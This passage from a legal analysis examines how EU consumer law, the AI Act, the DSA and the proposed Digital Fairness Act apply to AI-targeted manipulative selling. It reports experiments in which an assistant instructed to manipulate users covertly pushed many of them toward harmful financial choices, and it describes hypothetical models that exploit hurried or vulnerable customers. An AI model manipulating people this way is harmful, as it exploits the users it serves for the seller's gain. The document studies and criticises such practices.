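The Court kept the standard definition but emphasised the word "reasonably". A reasonably observant and circumspect person is not a perfect one, so cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. But a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that the practice, "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation", materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour.

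The judgment removes an important obstacle for those who think the directive already suffices, because a trader can no longer argue that the average consumer is by definition immune to biases. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the explicit recognition of biases new, though cautious, and expect it to matter most for digital practices. A targeted offer might satisfy the Court's wording more easily than a general one, since a model that selects a person, a moment and a message creates a specific situation.

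Those who want new concepts can point out that the Court did not respond to the suggestion that modern markets call for more protection, and did not consider whether vulnerability might be universal. Hinrichs and De Hert think the threshold looks rather high and that national courts will probably apply it differently. BEUC accepts that the ruling makes the definition flexible but denies that it captures the vulnerability of all consumers online. The requirement to establish distortion also strengthens the case for shifting the burden of proof.

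The part of the judgment on aggressive practices supports Hacker against Esposito and Ferreira, whose article appeared earlier in 2024. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary published five days after the ruling, the Court held that framing "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure", even if it is likely to create a bias. Such framing could still be misleading. To establish an aggressive practice, a claimant now has to prove more than that a design exploits a bias, though the ruling does not exclude every form of hidden influence from the rules on such practices.

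The same commentary lists the circumstances the Court mentioned, including the loan applicant's need, the complexity of the contracts and the short time to decide, none of which is a cognitive bias. *Who is the average consumer?* also argues that judges who define the average consumer are deciding how much protection people deserve, and that behavioural research cannot settle this. That seems right, though judges can still use research to find out whether a particular practice changes what people do.

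### How well personalised influence works

If targeting hardly changes behaviour, the case for new rules is weaker. Laux and colleagues treat its effectiveness as an open empirical question. They mention anecdotal evidence on both sides, including reports that Procter & Gamble cut its budget for targeted online advertising.

The Commission published a behavioural study on dark patterns and manipulative personalisation in 2022. The researchers found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the popular websites and apps they checked. They also ran an online experiment with 7,430 people in six member states. When exposed to dark patterns, about 47 per cent of average consumers and 51 per cent of vulnerable consumers made choices that did not match their preferences. The small gap fits the view that susceptibility is not confined to vulnerable groups. But these figures concern dark patterns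 in general and do not isolate what a firm gains by tailoring them to the individual.

The best-known field evidence on purchases comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). Matz and colleagues showed more than 3.5 million people Facebook advertisements with wording matched or mismatched to their inferred personality. Matching produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. Critics replied that Facebook's own system had influenced who saw which version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

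More recent experiments with AI systems mostly measure opinions. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal information about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without it. GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans when it lacked the information.

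A much larger experiment found that using personal data made models only slightly more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

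The larger study deserves more weight on the value of personal data because it directly compared personalised and unpersonalised AI messages across many models. But political opinions are a poor proxy for purchases, because people often hold them for years and have friends who share them, while a tired customer can accept an expensive payment plan in seconds. Telling a model someone's age and party is also much cruder than learning from thousands of earlier clicks which offers that person accepts late at night. Newer models are also more capable than those in both experiments.

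A model that persuades someone with accurate, relevant facts is not manipulating them under either of Hacker's two dimensions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), by Sabour and colleagues, comes closer to the legal problem. They gave 233 people financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional decisions. Each person had either a neutral assistant or one instructed to manipulate them covertly. In the financial tasks, about 62 per cent of those with the basic manipulative assistant shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those with the neutral one. Adding a set of explicit psychological tactics made no further difference. The decisions were hypothetical and the sample was small, but the experiment suggests that an assistant can do considerable harm even if personal data add little.

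This evidence supports rules against manipulative selling more strongly than rules aimed only at personalisation. A small effect can still matter to a large seller. If 4 per cent of a million people would buy without targeting and 4.5 per cent buy with it, the seller gains 5,000 sales, but eight out of nine buyers would have bought anyway. An individual buyer would therefore struggle to show that targeting caused their purchase, though a regulator with access to the seller's tests could show that it increased sales across the group.

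## The AI Act's ban and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Hacker called for measures that apply more broadly than the 2021 drafts. The EU has since adopted both drafts, and in November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which covers unfair selling in general. Each law's conditions exclude many targeted offers.

### The 2021 draft of the AI Act

Article 5 of the draft contained two bans on manipulation. One covered AI systems that used subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness". The other covered systems that exploited a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age or a physical or mental disability. Both applied only to systems used in order to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

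The draft ban would probably not have covered a lender who shows a teaser-rate card only to myopic people. The advertisement is visible, myopia is neither an age nor a disability, and the customer's loss is financial. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission noted that existing data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover other manipulation of adults. That supports Hacker's reading that the draft mainly applied outside commercial practices and left the UCPD central.

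Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticised the requirements of intent and harm. A firm could deny that it used a system "in order to" distort behaviour, and manipulation may cause harm gradually, without any single event serious enough to reach a threshold. They found the Commission's illustrations far-fetched, including one of an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers driving longer than is safe.

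Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, objected to defining vulnerability by group, because AI systems can find weaknesses in one individual at a time. A model might learn that one customer buys impulsively after midnight and another just after payday, though neither belongs to a group that the draft protected.

### What changed in the adopted text

The adopted Article 5(1)(a) and (b) address part of this criticism. The ban in point (a) still covers subliminal techniques and now also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to Recital 29, people may be unaware of such techniques, or aware of them but still unable to control or resist them. These two cases are close to Hacker's two dimensions of manipulation.

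Lawmakers also replaced "in order to" with "with the objective, or the effect". A lender can therefore no longer escape the ban just by showing that nobody meant to distort customers' behaviour. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Recital 29 keeps an exception for distortions resulting from outside factors that the firm could not reasonably foresee or control.

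Point (a) also has a new condition, which lawmakers took almost word for word from the UCPD. The technique must appreciably impair informed choice and thereby change what people decide, which is as hard for an authority to prove as it is under the directive. Point (b) requires only a material distortion of behaviour.

Harm must be "significant" but no longer has to be physical or psychological, and recital 29 mentions financial interests alongside health. The ban could therefore cover exploitative lending, but unlike the UCPD, it requires a minimum level of harm.

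Point (b) now protects individuals as well as groups, and it adds "a specific social or economic situation" to age and disability. Cohen's objection still applies, because the vulnerability must be due to one of these three grounds. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness can count as an economic situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone can experience it. Their example is a system that targets people who live in poor postcodes and are in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. Point (b) would not cover a lender that looked for impatience among people with comfortable incomes, so an authority would have to prove a manipulative or deceptive technique under point (a).

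It remains uncertain whether choosing who sees an honest advertisement is such a technique. The guidelines mention systems that tailor highly persuasive messages to a person's data or individual vulnerabilities. But under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. To decide whether an advertisement complies, an authority has to apply consumer law. The recital also describes the bans as complementary to the UCPD, and the guidelines draw on consumer law to explain when a distortion is material. The adopted text therefore widens the ban considerably, but the UCPD remains the main law for ordinary sales.

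### A small overcharge repeated many times

The harm requirement matters most when each consumer loses little. Suppose an online grocer has 60,000 customers who each order 50 times a year. Its model detects when a customer is in a hurry and uses a manipulative display to hide the cheaper brands. This adds an average of 2 euros to each order, so a customer loses 100 euros a year and the grocer gains 6 million.

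An authority could argue that the harm is significant because point (a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines treat scale as relevant. The grocer would reply that 100 euros a year is not significant for most households, and that if authorities could add up small losses, almost any practice of a large firm would meet the test for significant harm. This reply is strong, but weaker for customers who can barely afford food.

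Under the UCPD, the authority would not need to settle this question. It would have to show that the display was contrary to professional diligence and likely to make the average customer in the targeted group buy something different. A similar question arises for the appliance shop's stressed caller, because an extra 132 euros on a washing machine is a real loss but perhaps not a significant harm.

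### Emotion recognition and enforcement

The AI Act also regulates some of what Hacker calls mind-reading technologies. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the ban does not cover shops. Article 50 requires a firm that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. This would at least give the stressed caller a reason to ask for her data. The shop might argue that stress is not an emotion, because recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that detects only fatigue may fall outside the definition of emotion recognition.

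The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines have been possible since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and many member states missed the August deadline for designating them. Enforcement practice is still too limited to show how an authority would apply the bans to a seller.

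### The rules for online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA)'s rules on manipulation apply even without significant harm, but they bind only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and exempt most small firms. Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about whether X had verified an account.

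The DSA's ban does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, and the UCPD covers nearly everything a trader does to sell to consumers. The DSA therefore adds least when a marketplace pressures shoppers into buying, the kind of case that interests Hacker most, because the UCPD will usually apply instead.

Article 26(3) also bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. Article 28(2) bars them from showing advertisements based on profiling to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Neither has an exception for consent, so both are stricter than the GDPR. But impatience and a weakness for flattery are not special categories, so a platform may still use them to choose an adult's advertisements.

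Outsiders also have difficulty checking what the platforms do. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) finds that the DSA has so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users. It warns that the growing use of AI could worsen the advertising market's problems.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

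The DFA proposal comes closer to the breadth Hacker had in mind. The European Commission says in the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the UCPD dates from before the data and attention economy. The regulation would carry over the directive's rules and add a chapter on digital fairness. It would apply to offline as well as online sales.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation. The Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border infringements itself, and it can do so only under rules that apply directly, without national legislation. It could then impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to assess it separately under the general clause.

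#### Vulnerability

Article 5(3) would reword the test for vulnerable consumers. According to the blog, it would list disability, age, credulity and any particular misfortune or circumstance grave enough to cloud a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They also approve of Article 3(3), which would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

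The new wording would help a person who has just lost a job or a relative. Whether it would help the stressed caller is less clear, because a court may not consider a broken washing machine grave enough. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal 2026), an article by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, lists exhaustion and loneliness among the states that can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Many people are exhausted on ordinary days, and a requirement of gravity seems likely to exclude them. Myopia about money fits the wording even less well, since it is a lasting trait and not obviously a misfortune or a circumstance. For these consumers, a court would still have to rely on the ordinary test for targeted groups.

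#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the rule would bind every trader with an online interface and would have no exception for practices covered by consumer law. The online grocer would have to comply, and an authority would not have to show that anyone suffered significant harm.

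The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, these include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and making it needlessly complicated to refuse. The Commission could extend this list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues support that power but want it to cover the entire blacklist, including practices outside digital markets. Neither Article 10 nor an addition to the digital list would apply to the appliance shop's telephone call.

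Article 10 is also difficult to apply to targeted offers online, because it concerns how a trader designs, organises or operates an interface. If a trader shows two customers the same page and chooses only which loan to advertise to each, it can argue that the interface manipulates nobody. A court could answer that selecting the content is part of operating the interface. This is probably the better reading, since many interfaces consist of personalised content.

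#### Advertising based on profiling

Article 12 would directly restrict targeting in only two situations. Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use special categories of data to target anyone. The blog describes this as essentially extending the two DSA rules to traders that are not platforms.

In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker's law"), Meineck (2026) points out that advertisers could still legally sort adults by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. Meineck would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising but still allow ads based on context, such as ads for sports equipment in a fitness app. Such a ban would stop most targeted offers of the kind Hacker describes, though it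 would also stop harmless ones.

The Commission appears to have considered something in between. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain this ban. Meineck's account of Article 12 is consistent with this, although the claim about the impact assessment rests on the blog alone. The issue was certainly on the agenda. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the public consultation gave advertisements exploiting "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as an example of harmful targeting. The explanatory memorandum also describes the political mandate as covering online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

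If the blog is right, the Commission left out the provision closest to Hacker's central problem. The general clause would still apply to such advertising, but an authority would have to prove its case under the broader tests. Advertisers might also argue that lawmakers meant to allow all profiling except the two kinds they prohibited. This argument should fail because the general clause exists for practices that the specific rules do not cover. A sentence in the recitals could rule this argument out.

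#### Personalised prices

Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The proposal does protect vulnerable adults here. Meineck objects that a firm could still charge other consumers more because they look wealthy, and could even charge vulnerable people more if it is not certain enough that they are vulnerable.

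A requirement of reasonable certainty is a poor fit for statistical models. Suppose a model flags 1,000 customers, each with a 70 per cent probability of being in serious financial distress. The firm can expect about 700 of them to be in distress, yet it may not know this with reasonable certainty about any one person. Under both Article 12 and Article 13, traders need not process additional data to find out. This is sensible on privacy grounds, because shops should not have to investigate customers' misfortunes. But a firm that optimises only for revenue may never label anyone as vulnerable. For prices, a better test would be whether the firm could reasonably foresee that using its model would lead it to charge vulnerable people more.

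Article 13 might also not cover a seller who keeps prices the same but changes which ones a customer sees. The appliance shop's silence about its cheaper payment plan might count as personalised pricing, depending on how courts interpret the term, but the effect on the caller's bill is the same either way.

The four laws differ mainly in whom they bind, which weaknesses they cover and how much harm they require.

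| Law | Who must comply | Weaknesses covered | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD | All traders dealing with consumers | Potentially any, with a special test for infirmity, age and credulity | None, but a likely effect on a transactional decision |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Providers and users of AI systems | Any under (a), if the technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive; age, disability and social or economic situation under (b) | Significant harm |
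| DSA, Articles 25, 26(3) and 28(2) | Online platforms, except most small firms | Potentially any through the interface; in advertising, only minority and special categories of data | None |
| DFA (proposed) | All traders, with some rules only for online interfaces | As under the UCPD, plus grave personal circumstances; narrower rules for advertising and prices | None in general; likely harm for personalised prices |

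### Reactions and the state of the proposal

Companies opposed the plan before the Commission published it. The think tank EPC reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others said in the consultation that existing EU law already addresses these harms. In a milder response published in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations ask lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to avoid new burdens for businesses that comply.

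Companies are partly right, since the UCPD's general clause can cover many of these practices. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. This is a good argument for a blacklist, and it applies at least as strongly to the exploitation of individual weaknesses, which is harder to prove than a fake notification. But the proposal adds much less on that kind of exploitation.

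BEUC's press release *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, issued the day before publication, supports the DFA. BEUC considers the DSA and the AI Act limited in scope and the UCPD a safety net that needed reworking. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission estimates that the package, which includes stronger enforcement, could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the estimate includes the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to dark patterns, so it does not show what restricting targeted offers would achieve.

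Other critics think the proposal leaves too much to consumers. Article 17 would mostly require firms to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected switching these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal and Meineck fear a repeat of cookie banners. The criticism applies especially to manipulation, because a person whose self-control has been weakened by a design is less able to look for the setting.

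Meineck also finds the protection of vulnerable adults, such as credulous people, inconsistent. The proposal would shield them from harmful personalised prices. Loot boxes, which are paid virtual surprises in games, resemble gambling, but the proposal would ban their sale only to minors. Adults would get information about the odds and an option to disable the boxes.

As of early December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal, and either may still add or remove provisions. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so even if it entered into force in January 2028, it would not bind traders until January 2029. Until then, the UCPD remains the main law on manipulative selling.
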